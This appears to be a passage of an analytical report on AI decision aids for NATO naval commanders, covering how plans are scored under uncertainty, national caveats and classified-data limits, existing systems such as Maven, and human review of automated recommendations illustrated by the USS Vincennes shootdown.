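The advice changes when the intelligence staff's estimate reaches 40 per cent and again at 50. If the staff raises its estimate from 38 to 52 per cent, the option of transiting now falls from first place to last, even though the ships and routes are the same.

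The table also shows why a system should test each plan against more than one enemy response. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) recommends testing every plan, ideally, against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course of action. The design by Park and colleagues uses only the most likely one. At a 45 per cent probability of hostility, the most likely response is still passive, so a system built this way would recommend transiting now, the plan with the lowest expected score of the three.

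Under NATO doctrine, staffs are also to treat wargame results as data points about risk and opportunity, which neither validate nor invalidate a plan. A program that labels its top plan "validated" because it won most simulated runs goes beyond what the doctrine allows.

### Regret

Sometimes nobody can give a credible probability. The commander can then compare plans by their regret, which is the difference between a plan's score and the best score that any plan could have achieved against the same enemy response:

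regret of plan c in situation s = (highest score of any plan in s) − (score of c in s)

| Plan | Regret if passive | Regret if hostile | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit now | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Longer route | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The minimax regret rule selects the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is waiting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes maximum regret as a plan's greatest distance from the optimum. Waiting is close to the best plan against either enemy response, though it is not the best against either.

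Another rule, maximin, picks the plan with the highest worst score. Here it also picks waiting, which never scores below 60. But the two rules can disagree. If transiting now scored 90 and 45, its maximum regret would be 25 and that of waiting would be 30, so minimax regret would pick transiting now while maximin would still pick waiting.

Adding a poor plan can change which of the other plans has the lowest maximum regret, which is a problem when software generates the options. Suppose a program adds a fourth plan, an early attack on the boats, which scores 0 if the adversary would have stayed passive and 95 if it is hostile. The maximum regret of waiting rises to 35, while that of the longer route stays at 30. The recommendation therefore changes from waiting to the longer route, even though the added plan ranks last and the rules of engagement may forbid it. This is another reason to remove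 forbidden plans before the calculation starts.

Choosing a plan without estimating the probability of hostility can also lower the expected score. If the chance of hostility is really 5 per cent, transiting now has an expected score of 77.5, and a commander who waits gives up 17.5 points to guard against something unlikely. Under NATO doctrine, the staff instead recommend the plan most likely to succeed within the commander's attitude to risk and acceptable costs. If this commander refuses any plan that could score below 40, transiting now is ruled out whatever the probability, leaving the other two plans.

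### Where the scores come from

Each score usually combines several criteria. Suppose the staff rated the escort plans for safety and punctuality and gave each criterion half the weight.

| Plan | Passive: safety, punctuality | Hostile: safety, punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| Transit now | 80, 80 | 20, 40 |
| Wait | 90, 30 | 90, 30 |
| Longer route | 80, 20 | 90, 50 |

Averaging each pair gives the original scores. With other weights, the same ratings lead to different advice.

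| Weight on safety | Transit now is best | Waiting is best | Longer route is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Hostility below 51% | Never | Above 51% |
| 50% | Below 40% | 40–50% | Above 50% |
| 70% | Below 15% | 15–63% | Above 63% |

Two officers could agree on every rating and on a 45 per cent chance of hostility but still disagree about the plan because they weight safety differently. The program recommends waiting if safety gets half the weight and sailing now if it gets 40 per cent.

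Designers sometimes set the weights themselves. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that positions the platoons of a land battalion. For each plan, it adds the enemy strength that breaks through to 0.2 times the battalion's own losses, then subtracts 0.1 times the enemy's losses. The plan with the lowest total ranks first. Since both sides' starting strengths are the same for every plan, this is equivalent to minimising 1.1 × surviving enemy strength − 0.2 × surviving own strength. A plan that stops one more unit of enemy strength can therefore rank higher even if it loses up to 5.5 more units of the battalion's own. That trade-off may suit a last line of defence, but the commander should know about it before accepting the ranking. Schubert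 and colleagues give the order of priority behind the weights but don't derive the values.

NATO lets the commander compare plans using written comments, words such as "good" and "bad", numerical ratings or rank order, and wants the same criteria and weights applied to every plan. Rank order discards a lot of information. In the escort, the three plans rank first, second and third against a passive adversary and third, second and first against a hostile one. Each plan's ranks add up to four, so rank order can't separate them.

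The College of Maritime Operational Warfare calls the comparison subjective and says the best method is to set out advantages and disadvantages without numbers. One reason for caution about numbers is that staffs make mistakes with weights even in small tables. Schropfer, a US Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review*, calls improper weighting a common error that makes a decision matrix give incorrect results. Software would prevent multiplication errors, but the staff would still have to judge whether safety deserves 40 or 50 per cent of the weight, and the total may hide that judgement.

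### An opponent who reacts to the plan

The calculations so far use the same probability of hostility for all three plans, but the adversary may decide what to do after seeing which one the escort has chosen. Suppose the intelligence staff puts the probability of hostility at 30 per cent, which makes transiting now the best plan, with an expected score of 65. If the sight of a lone frigate raises that probability to 60 per cent, the plan's expected score falls to 50. Transiting now beats waiting only if the probability stays below 40 per cent after the adversary has seen the frigate.

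The longer route has a similar weakness, because its score of 70 depends on the boats staying where they are. If they follow the tanker and the score drops to 40, waiting dominates the longer route, and there is no reason to consider that route.

Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, tested this problem in a small simulation of where to base 20 military assets. They measured success by a combination of readiness, geographic coverage and cost. In one case the planning program used a misleading estimate, which gave a 95 per cent chance of no threat and a 5 per cent chance of a severe attack on the most valuable base, and it put all the assets at that base. When the simulated adversary always saw the placement and adapted to it, the program's result fell by 64 per cent.

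A second version of the program recalculated its placement after each enemy response. In the misleading case, it kept most of its performance and did 158 per cent better than the first version. But under two other threat estimates, again with an adversary that saw everything, it did 58 and 60 per cent worse than the first version. Norris and colleagues attribute these failures to the repeated recalculation, which can settle on a bad placement. A commander therefore needs to know which opponents a "robust" plan was tested against. The adversary in this simulation could only shift its effort among listed scenarios, whereas learning opponents, like those in GhostPlay, can find replies that nobody listed.

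The length of that list also affects the results. Against threats concentrated on the most valuable bases, the program's advantage over a simple rule was 19.8 per cent with five scenarios and 9.9 per cent with 100. Norris and colleagues conclude that 5 to 20 well-chosen scenarios capture most of the benefit. But a short list may instead inflate the program's measured advantage, since the program appears to have been scored on the same scenarios it planned for. Testing it on new scenarios would help show which explanation is right.

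The escort can react as well. In the College of Maritime Operational Warfare's wargame, planners present an action, a red cell responds as a thinking enemy would, and the planners adjust the plan to correct the weakness. Suppose they add an order to turn back if the boats leave harbour, and this raises the hostile score for transiting now from 30 to 45. Transiting now is then best up to a 55 per cent chance of hostility, and waiting is never best. A program that scores plans only as they stood before the wargame may reject a plan that one added order would have fixed.

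### Different plans, same assumption

A long list of high-scoring plans often contains many near-copies, so Schubert and colleagues group similar plans together. Their program starts with 256 widely spread platoon placements and improves them step by step. With ten platoons, it evaluates about 4,500 placements. It then groups plans that have similar platoon positions and similar scores, and shows the best plan from each group. With seven platoons, this produced 51 groups, only two of which contained a plan that stopped the enemy.

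Grouping plans by score as well as position can hide from the commander how fragile a plan is. If two plans differ by one platoon but have very different results, the program may show them as separate alternatives. Schubert and colleagues note that grouping by position alone makes this sensitivity to small changes easier to study, though they chose to group by both.

The simulation behind all 51 groups keeps the enemy platoons on fixed routes no matter how the battle develops, and it ignores terrain and weather. If the enemy takes another road, the best plans in every group may fail, however different they look on the map.

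The same thing could happen to the escort, since all three plans assume that the tanker's destination port stays open. If each plan has a 20 per cent chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent. If half of each plan's risk comes from the port closing, that chance rises to about 10 per cent.

A program can look for this problem by listing each plan's assumptions and marking those common to all the plans. It would still miss any that nobody wrote down. The staff may also have received some as facts, because the US Navy's planning process has subordinate commanders treat their higher headquarters' assumptions that way. If the software stores "the port will be open" as a fact, it will never test a plan with the port closed. The College's guide says that planners must confirm or disprove their assumptions, or count them as risk, and software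 could record which of these they have done for each one.

### What the display should show

In the escort at 45 per cent, waiting scores 60 and the longer route 59. If each score is the average of 100 simulated runs, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap between two plans has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 runs per plan, the standard error would fall to about 0.1 points and the decimals would look trustworthy, but the extra runs would not correct a wrong probability or a poor model of the boats.

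The probability of hostility is also uncertain. If the intelligence staff can only narrow it to between 30 and 60 per cent, each of the three plans is best somewhere in that range. A display that shows only "45%" and a single winner hides this and makes automation bias more likely. A more useful display would include the following:

| Item | In the escort |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Wait 60, longer route 59, transit now 57.5 |
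| Probability of hostility | 45%, with a plausible range of 30–60%; source: intelligence staff |
| Weights | Safety 50%, punctuality 50%; source: task-group staff |
| Where the advice changes | Transit now below 40% hostility, or if safety's weight falls below 46%; longer route above 50% hostility |
| Maximum regret | Wait 20, longer route 30, transit now 40 |
| Shared assumption | The destination port stays open |

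Similarly, Norris and colleagues propose an interface that would show the three best placements, explain the trade-offs of each in plain language, and list the scenarios in which each is best. If the ranking depended too much on the choice of scenarios, an alert would suggest collecting more intelligence before committing forces. They do not test the interface on commanders, and Schubert and colleagues leave open how best to present their groups of plans.

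The escort figures give an upper limit on the value of such intelligence. If the commander could learn the adversary's intention before choosing, the frigate would transit now against a passive adversary and take the longer route against a hostile one. The expected score would be 0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × 70 = 75.5, which is 15.5 points better than waiting. A reconnaissance flight might be the best advice if its delay and risk lower the score by less than it gains, even though it is not one of the three plans. The gain would be below 15.5 points if the flight counted the boats in harbour without revealing what their crews will do when a lone frigate appears.

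Schubert and colleagues warn that a commander who sees only the best plan can do little except accept or reject it, and may end up ignoring the system. NATO doctrine also lets the commander modify a plan, merge several, or order a new one. In the escort, the frigate could sail now, stop short of the boats, and let the second frigate catch up. A commander is more likely to think of this after seeing that transiting now loses points on safety and waiting loses points on punctuality.

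## Advice for a multinational task-force commander

That combined plan works only if the second frigate's captain is allowed to follow the task-group commander's orders. When the frigates come from different countries, one government may have forbidden its ship to approach that coast, or to use force in defence of a tanker. The highest-scoring plan can then be one that nobody has the authority to order. The commander's software may also lack facts that an ally's crew knows, because the country that gathered those facts has not released them to the whole group.

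### Allied Maritime Command and the standing groups

Allied Maritime Command (MARCOM), in Northwood, England, is NATO's central headquarters for naval operations. Its commander serves as a maritime component commander and as the main naval adviser to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who is responsible for all NATO operations. Under NATO doctrine, three subordinate commanders handle submarines, maritime aircraft and surface ships for MARCOM. The headquarters follows events at sea from its Maritime Operations Centre, according to The Brussels Times' *UK defence innovation takes centre stage during high-level NATO visit*.

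NATO has four permanent groups of ships. Two consist of frigates and destroyers, two centre on mine-countermeasures vessels, and command of each group rotates every six months, according to the Lithuanian Armed Forces. The groups can be small; UK Defence Journal's *Italian Navy leads NATO maritime presence in Mediterranean* listed an Italian frigate, a Canadian frigate and a Spanish support ship in Standing NATO Maritime Group 2, under an Italian admiral.

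The Royal Navy (2026) announced that Commodore Maryla Ingham and her staff had taken over Standing NATO Maritime Group 1 from a Spanish admiral on 10 April. A new staff could inherit its predecessor's planning software, including the scoring weights and the list of what each ship may do. Unless someone reviews those settings at the handover, the software's advice to the new commander will reflect the last commander's priorities.

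The headquarters above a group can also change. According to the Lithuanian account, MARCOM oversees all four groups directly, whereas *NATO Prepares to Demonstrate its Greenland Defense Plans* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) places Group 1 under Joint Force Command Norfolk, in Virginia, for exercises in the High North. Both may be right, because SACEUR can direct MARCOM to provide a naval command for a joint force commander. Software with an outdated chain of command could send a request for more ships to the wrong headquarters.

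### How much authority a country hands over

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) sets out how a national warship comes under a NATO commander. The North Atlantic Council, in which the member governments take NATO's political decisions, authorises an operation. Each country then transfers authority over its ships to SACEUR on its own conditions. SACEUR delegates some of that authority to a lower commander, who may delegate some of it again. Nobody can hand down more than he or she received:

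what the task-group commander may order ⊆ what MARCOM may order ⊆ what SACEUR may order ⊆ what the country transferred

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Suppose a country lends frigate D for 90 days to watch and escort shipping in the Baltic. No commander in the chain of command can send D to the North Sea or use it on day 91, even if a plan that does so scores well.

How a commander can use a ship also depends on the type of authority he has over it. If SACEUR has operational command of a ship, he can use it anywhere in his area of operations. A commander with operational control can use it only within the strategic plan that the Council approved, and normally cannot split up the unit that the country sent.

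The country may also keep some say over maintenance and supply. A program could therefore list D as available on Wednesday even though D's own navy has booked it into port for repairs.

### Turning national limits into constraints

A planning program can apply a government's limits only after someone has rewritten them as conditions that it can test. Here are some invented examples:

| What the government says | What the program has to check |
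|---|---|
| Frigate C stays out of one state's territorial waters | C's position is outside the boundary at every hour |
| Frigates A and B operate together | Any task that moves A also moves B |
| Frigate D may use force only to defend itself | D doesn't count as a defender of merchant ships |
| Boarding a ship needs approval from the capital | The request goes out at least three hours before the boarding |
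| Only two allies may see a sonar report | Nobody else's copy of the plan uses or shows it |

The work starts with a complete list of the limits on each country's forces. Under NATO doctrine, for instance, assessors establish the political and military limits on a non-member country's forces before the alliance accepts its contribution. A language model could search the documents for such limits, but a person should check its list. The pass rate for limits in MA-Bench was 72 per cent, though those limits were not national caveats. At that rate, if its errors were independent, a model would find all the caveats on a force with five of them only 19 per cent of the time.

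The staff then records which ship each limit binds, for which tasks, where, when, and who can lift it. A legal adviser should check the wording, since "escort" or "boarding" can mean different things to two governments. After that the program can test every assignment:

x(s, k, t) ≤ T(s, k, t) × C(s, k, t) × R(s, k, t)

Here x is 1 if the plan gives ship s task k at time t, and 0 otherwise. The plan can make that assignment only if T, C and R are all 1. T is 1 if the country has transferred the necessary authority, C is 1 if no caveat prohibits the task, and R is 1 if the ship's rules of engagement permit it.

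Some limits apply to the group and not to any one ship. Frigate D could stay beside the merchant ships for the whole passage and pass every check on its own position, but if D is allowed to defend only itself, the merchant ships have no protection. The program must also require that, at every hour, at least one ship beside them is allowed to defend others.

Caveats can also leave the group with no backup ship for a task. Four ships can divide four tasks, one each, in 24 ways. If one government forbids its ship to board other vessels, 18 ways remain, and if three governments do, only 6 remain. All six give the boarding to the same ship, so if its engine failed, none of them would work. A display of the six permitted options would hide this unless it also showed how many ships could take over each task.

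### When the best option is forbidden

In a hypothetical case, a NATO group wants to board a tanker that its staff suspects of cutting a cable. The tanker is making 12 knots and will leave the area where the group may act in five hours. Three frigates are behind it and can each make 24 knots, so they can gain 12 nautical miles an hour. NATO's rules of engagement for the operation allow the boarding, but the three frigates' governments have set their own limits.

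| Frigate | Distance behind | Reaches the tanker after | Chance of boarding in time | May it board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 miles | 1 hour | 90% | No, its government forbids boarding |
| C | 24 miles | 2 hours | 85% | Only if the tanker's crew does not resist |
| B | 48 miles | 4 hours | 70% | Yes |

A program without the caveats recommends D. Suppose D's captain takes half an hour to confirm that the government still forbids it, while B waits where it is. The tanker gains six miles in that time, so B is 54 miles behind and needs four and a half hours to catch up. B reaches the tanker just as it leaves the area, and the half-hour delay has used up the hour B had to spare.

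A program given the caveats would recommend B. It might leave out C because it cannot determine whether a crew that ignores the radio is resisting, which is a question a lawyer has to answer. D's government could also change its mind. If there is a 40 per cent chance that it agrees after three hours, and D would then have an 80 per cent chance of boarding in time, sending B at once and asking D's government anyway raises the chance of success from 70 per cent to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74 per cent.

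The best first move is for B and C to set off while D keeps the tanker in sight and the staff puts one question to the lawyer and another to D's capital. The answers would hardly change this move. A program that only ranks ships won't suggest it, because it treats each caveat as permanent. The program needs to store who can lift a caveat and how long they usually take. The staff should also ask whether D is allowed to guide another country's boarding party to the tanker, because D's government may object to that too.

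The program can list forbidden options separately from the ranking and show what each would gain. Here, lifting D's caveat would gain 20 percentage points over sending B alone, which gives the commander a concrete argument to take to D's government. The list must be kept secret, because if the tanker's owners learned that D may not board, their best course would be to stay close to D.

### What allied ships can tell each other

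The recommendation can be no better than the tactical picture it is based on, and allied ships share much less than their sensors collect. Much of what they share travels over tactical data links, radio networks that carry short, standardized messages. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* explains that Link 16, a secure NATO standard, carries limited information such as friendly positions and finished tracks. Each ship must turn its radar echoes into a track before it can share them, and it discards echoes it cannot confidently identify.

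Those discarded echoes could be useful if combined. Suppose each frigate's software keeps only echoes at least four times as strong as the background noise, and two frigates both pick up a small boat at three times the noise, so neither reports it. If one program had both raw signals and could line them up, adding them would double the echo but increase the noise only about 1.4 times, assuming independent noise. The combined echo would be 4.2 times the noise, which is strong enough to keep. An adviser that receives only tracks will not account for the boat in its plans.

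National systems often cannot exchange raw signals because countries, and sometimes services within one country, run separate command systems on proprietary software. Modern software might translate between these systems, but ships at sea also have poor connections. In Naval News' *NATO Navies Need Data Mastery for Battlespace Domination*, Captain Bryan McCavour of the Royal Navy calls for broadcasts that move "data in kilobytes – not terabytes", so that ships can update their picture of the situation without transmitting. He also wants computing power both ashore and at sea.

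Over a slow link of 2,400 bits (300 bytes) a second, a 10-kilobyte order takes 33 seconds to arrive, while a 100-megabyte package of imagery takes almost four days. So a headquarters ashore can send a flagship its conclusions but not all the material behind them, and the flagship can send back only a brief summary of what has changed since.

### What one ally may not pass to another

The legal limits would remain even with better links. According to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on military transformation, said on 25 November 2026 that the alliance already had the technology to connect its members' systems but could not share classified data on a large scale. He suggested that AI could help by masking the sensitive parts of a report.

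In Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said that the 32 members share even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. AI-generated intelligence is harder to share because the recipient needs to know whose model produced it, what data the model was trained on, and what assumptions and confidence threshold it used. Lynch wants a common model and interface for the whole alliance. That would make results easier to compare, but the same mistake could mislead every ship at once, and the countries would still have to agree on what data to put in.

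When a program combines sources, its plan carries the restrictions of all of them. Suppose countries A and B are allowed to see one report, and countries B and D another. Only B is allowed to see a plan that relies on both. If the plan draws on a few more restricted reports, no country may be allowed to read it, including the one whose admiral commands the group.

If the staff run the adviser only on data that everyone may see, it will lack information that some of its users have. An officer who has read his own country's submarine report, for example, may reject a recommendation for a reason he cannot disclose. The staff can instead keep a separate version for each country, but captains from different countries will then receive different recommendations for the same situation.

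Software can enforce some of these rules. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke works on Maven Smart System NATO, the alliance's data and planning platform. In AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, he describes a tag that marks an image "not for targeting" and keeps it out of the targeting process. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on officers not to forward an email. An image's label does not automatically cover a paragraph that a language model writes from that image, so the software must give the paragraph the strictest label of any source it used. Lubecke warns that countries' control of their data is at risk if language models are run over large collections of data without such a framework.

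### Working out a secret from the advice

Officers may be able to infer a restricted fact from a recommendation even if the text never mentions it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a submarine is waiting on the direct route, and only country A's intelligence service would know. The adviser, which has A's report, recommends a detour 90 per cent of the time when there is a submarine and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. A captain from country C sees a detour and can calculate:

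P(submarine | detour) = 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 67%

He has learned most of what A wanted to withhold. If the program also recommended detours on half of the days without a submarine, the same calculation would give 17 per cent, but the group would waste a lot of fuel and time. The program can protect the report completely only by giving C the same advice whether or not the report exists, and then the report cannot help C's ship avoid the submarine.

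Repeated questions make the problem worse. If the edge of the dangerous area lies somewhere along a 64-mile line, a captain who can ask whether a given point is safe needs only six answers to locate the edge to within a mile. Limiting the number of queries would help, and so would rounding the forbidden area outwards to a large standard box. Staffs can also release a vaguer report, such as a warning about a whole stretch of sea that leaves out the source and time. The country that owns the information should choose how vague to be, since it bears the loss if the source stops providing information.

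Under NATO's principles of responsible use, people should be able to trace AI results, but C's captain cannot trace advice to a report he is not allowed to read.

### What exists, and whom it advises

The closest match to a course-of-action adviser for naval headquarters is the AI that the US Navy has announced for its Maritime Operations Centers. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) reports an April speech in which Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, said the AI would anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend courses of action. He described plans and gave no results. ExecutiveBiz's *Why the Navy Wants AI & Other Advanced Tech in MOCs*, an article promoting a conference, says that there are ten such centres and that the navy still planned to issue the manual that will introduce AI to them. The centres belong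 to fleet headquarters and are mostly ashore. The navy's 2024 plan called for them to connect with allies, but nothing published explains how an allied captain would receive advice based on American intelligence.

NATO has gone further with Maven Smart System NATO, which the American company Palantir supplies. NATO's communications agency completed the purchase in March 2025. Rozouvan reports in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* that by March 2026 the system was running at SACEUR's headquarters in Belgium and at Joint Force Command Brunssum in the Netherlands, and that Joint Force Command Norfolk was due to receive it that spring. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, told her, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

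Task Force Maven, a team of eight at SACEUR's headquarters, runs the programme. Its director, Colonel Arnel David, told a conference that the team had linked 15 other systems to Maven in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that users built more than 50 applications on the system during 2025 and that it meets the NATO standards for security labels on data. More than 10,000 people use Maven.

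The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that Maven reached that milestone on 22 June 2026 and may now run on NATO's classified network. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* refers instead to "initial operating capability". Both terms mean that the system meets requirements for use, but neither measures how good its advice is.

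Maven appears to propose plans. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian article relaying a report in The Times, says Maven estimates the nearest available forces, the time to strike and the fuel required, then suggests options to commanders. These estimates are useful, but they resemble the speed and fuel tests that any feasible plan must pass. The article does not say whether the options account for national caveats or an opponent's reply.

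The exercises provide little evidence about naval use. NATO ran Maven in Steadfast Duel 2025, an exercise for joint operational and strategic headquarters, according to the Joint Warfare Centre. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated the scripting and the opposing force's responses, which helps the people who run an exercise more than the commander being trained. Colonel David led an AI wargaming experiment at Oxford Brookes University in November 2026. By then, everyone in Allied Command Operations, which includes MARCOM, could use Maven. David said senior officers supported it and the resistance came from his peers, who preferred PowerPoint.

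The tools in use at sea and in MARCOM itself do narrower jobs. *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*, from NATO's maritime research centre (CMRE), describes Mainsail, a prototype that MARCOM's staff uses daily. It gives alerts when vessels behave oddly near undersea cables and pipelines. CMRE also helped develop a sonar prediction program as a decision aid for the crews of a class of Italian frigates.

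| System | What it provides | Whom it serves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in US maritime operations centers | Courses of action, predictions | Fleet headquarters, mostly ashore | Announced plan |
| Maven Smart System NATO | Shared data, planning, options | Headquarters ashore | In use; quality of advice unpublished |
| Mainsail | Alerts about suspicious vessels | MARCOM, ashore | Prototype in daily use |
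| Sonar Performance Predictor | Expected sonar performance | Italian frigates, afloat | Extended in 2025 |

No public source appears to describe the staff of a standing group using Maven for advice aboard their flagship. The staff may well receive plans or tracks from a headquarters that uses Maven, but they would then depend on the link to shore.

The most relevant trial at sea tested data sharing, not advice. In September 2025, during two exercises off Portugal, CMRE tested the Data Mesh platform, on which each owner publishes data with a classification level and others request access. CMRE's *Maritime Resource Enablers* reports more than 150 users and hundreds of shared data products. This is good evidence that owners can share data quickly and still control it. But the pilot phase concentrated on public and unclassified data and left the hardest cases, those involving classified data,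 for later.

### When two countries' systems disagree

Allies may not settle on one system. France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in 2026 as an answer to Maven, and the Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to Palantir's products within two years, AFCEA reported. The European Council on Foreign Relations illustrates the risk of relying on another country's software with the case of Ukraine, which could not at first use British and French cruise missiles against targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data needed American approval. In a NATO force, the country that supplies the software could similarly limit what an ally's ship can do, even if the ally's own caveats include no such limit.

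A commander whose force uses several systems will sometimes get conflicting advice. Suppose frigate A's software recommends passing north of an island and frigate C's recommends passing south. A course midway between the two would run both ships aground. The staff has to find out why the recommendations differ, because the reason determines who can resolve the disagreement.

| Reason for the disagreement | Who can settle it |
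|---|---|
| Only A's system has a submarine report | Country A, by releasing the report or a vaguer version |
| The systems weigh speed and safety differently | The commander who directs both ships |
| C's system contains an outdated caveat | Country C |
| The systems predict different moves by the opponent | The commander, after the staff has tested both predictions |

The staff can narrow down the cause by running both systems on only the data that both countries may see, with the same weights and caveats. If the systems now agree, something that was removed or changed caused the disagreement, and the staff can restore the original inputs one at a time to find it. C's officers might learn from this that A has a secret report, though not what it contains. A program like CIAO, which arbitrated between software agents in the Intelligent Ship project, would need both countries' restricted data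 to do the same job, so the governments would first have to trust it with data they won't show each other.

The chain of command determines who decides. Within a task group, it is the officer in tactical command. When two commanders of equal rank support each other's operations, NATO doctrine says that their common superior settles any dispute they cannot resolve through discussion, usually by setting priorities. An officer with only coordinating authority can require the parties to consult but not to agree, and must refer unresolved disputes to a higher authority. SACEUR sets priorities between operations. None of these officers can order frigate C to do what its government did not authorise, so a commander may decide that C's software is wrong about the better route and still be unable to send C along that route.

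A missile attack leaves no time for any of this. If two ships' systems each pick one of two equally dangerous missiles at random, half the time they pick the same one and the other missile gets no response. The anti-air warfare commander therefore has to decide before the group sails which system's assignments the ships will follow, and which ship takes over if the link between the ships fails.

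## How people review a recommendation, and how review fails

Before the group sails, the anti-air warfare commander also has to decide which recommendations an officer will check during an attack, and what happens if nobody checks one in time. That depends on the level of automation.

| Level | What the software does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Shows tracks and warnings | Nothing happens |
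| Recommendation with approval | Proposes a response and waits | The recommendation lapses |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces a response and carries it out after a set time | The response goes ahead |

Suppose a new recommendation arrives every 30 seconds and an officer needs 45 seconds to check each one. After ten minutes, 20 have arrived and the officer has checked 13. If the software needs approval to act, the other seven are still waiting, and some good ones may now be too late. If it acts unless vetoed, those seven may have gone ahead unchecked, including any that were wrong.

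Tate and Cooke describe a similar range for the Intelligent Ship project, from decision support to full automation. They suggest that a ship could move between levels of automation as the threat, the workload and the crew's trust in the software change. The officer must then always know which level is in force. They compare this to driver assistance in cars, where the driver must know who is responsible for steering. They want a clear policy on when the level may change.

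### What the officer needs

Review can catch a mistake only if the officer has time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse.

| Need | Information only | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | To work out a response | To check the proposal while it can still work | To check it and cancel before the software acts |
| Independent information | A second sensor or report | Evidence that the software did not use | The same evidence, on display when the countdown starts |
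| Competence | To decide unaided | To recognise a bad proposal | To recognise one almost at once |
| Authority | To choose a response | To refuse without asking a senior officer | To cancel, and to switch off the automatic mode |

An officer with a full screen can easily overlook a lack of independent information, because the screen seems to show plenty. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, eight because of a bad radar track and two because of faulty scoring. An officer who checks them against the same radar track can catch at most the two scoring errors. To catch any of the other eight, the officer needs independent information, such as a camera image, a radio intercept or a report from another ship.

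Standing orders can also make an officer's authority to reject a recommendation merely nominal. If they tell the crew to follow the software unless they can prove it wrong, an officer who has doubts but no proof must accept the recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that when procedures require more trust in a program than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them and not with the operator.

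### What USS Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. Its Aegis combat system, one of the most capable then at sea, recorded the sensor data and the operators' button presses, so investigators could compare them with what the crew had said. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

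The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds later. He had heard of a possible threat about four minutes before deciding, and had less than a minute for the final choice. His ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear.

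| | What the ship recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, reaching 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | A descent towards the ship |
| Transponder | Mode III code 6760 | Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | A turn out of the route into an attack |

The transponder error probably began with an operator's range setting, which accepted replies from around Bandar Abbas and did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The Mode II reply appeared only once, and it may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator identified the contact as an F-14, and that label went into the system.

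The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept announcing over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which someone who already expects an attack rejects information that does not fit. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without looking at his own console. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time.

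So the crew could have got independent information at a glance, but nobody with influence over the decision used it. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending. If they had picked this up from the voice circuit, their agreement added no evidence, just as a classifier that copies another adds none. The captain had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check.

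Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this in an endorsement that the U.S. Department of Defense (1988) published with the inquiry. He wrote that the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and argued that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The aircraft was also approaching a ship in combat and had not answered repeated warnings. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner, because the captain would still have had no proof that it was civilian.

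Aegis recorded the airliner's altitude and transponder code accurately, but the crew overlooked data. Kahn and colleagues instead write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry does not support this, and according to Crowe, nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify types of aircraft. The crew's failure was different from refusing a machine's advice, and a better classifier would not necessarily have prevented it.

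The mistakes also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor.

### Displays that help people check

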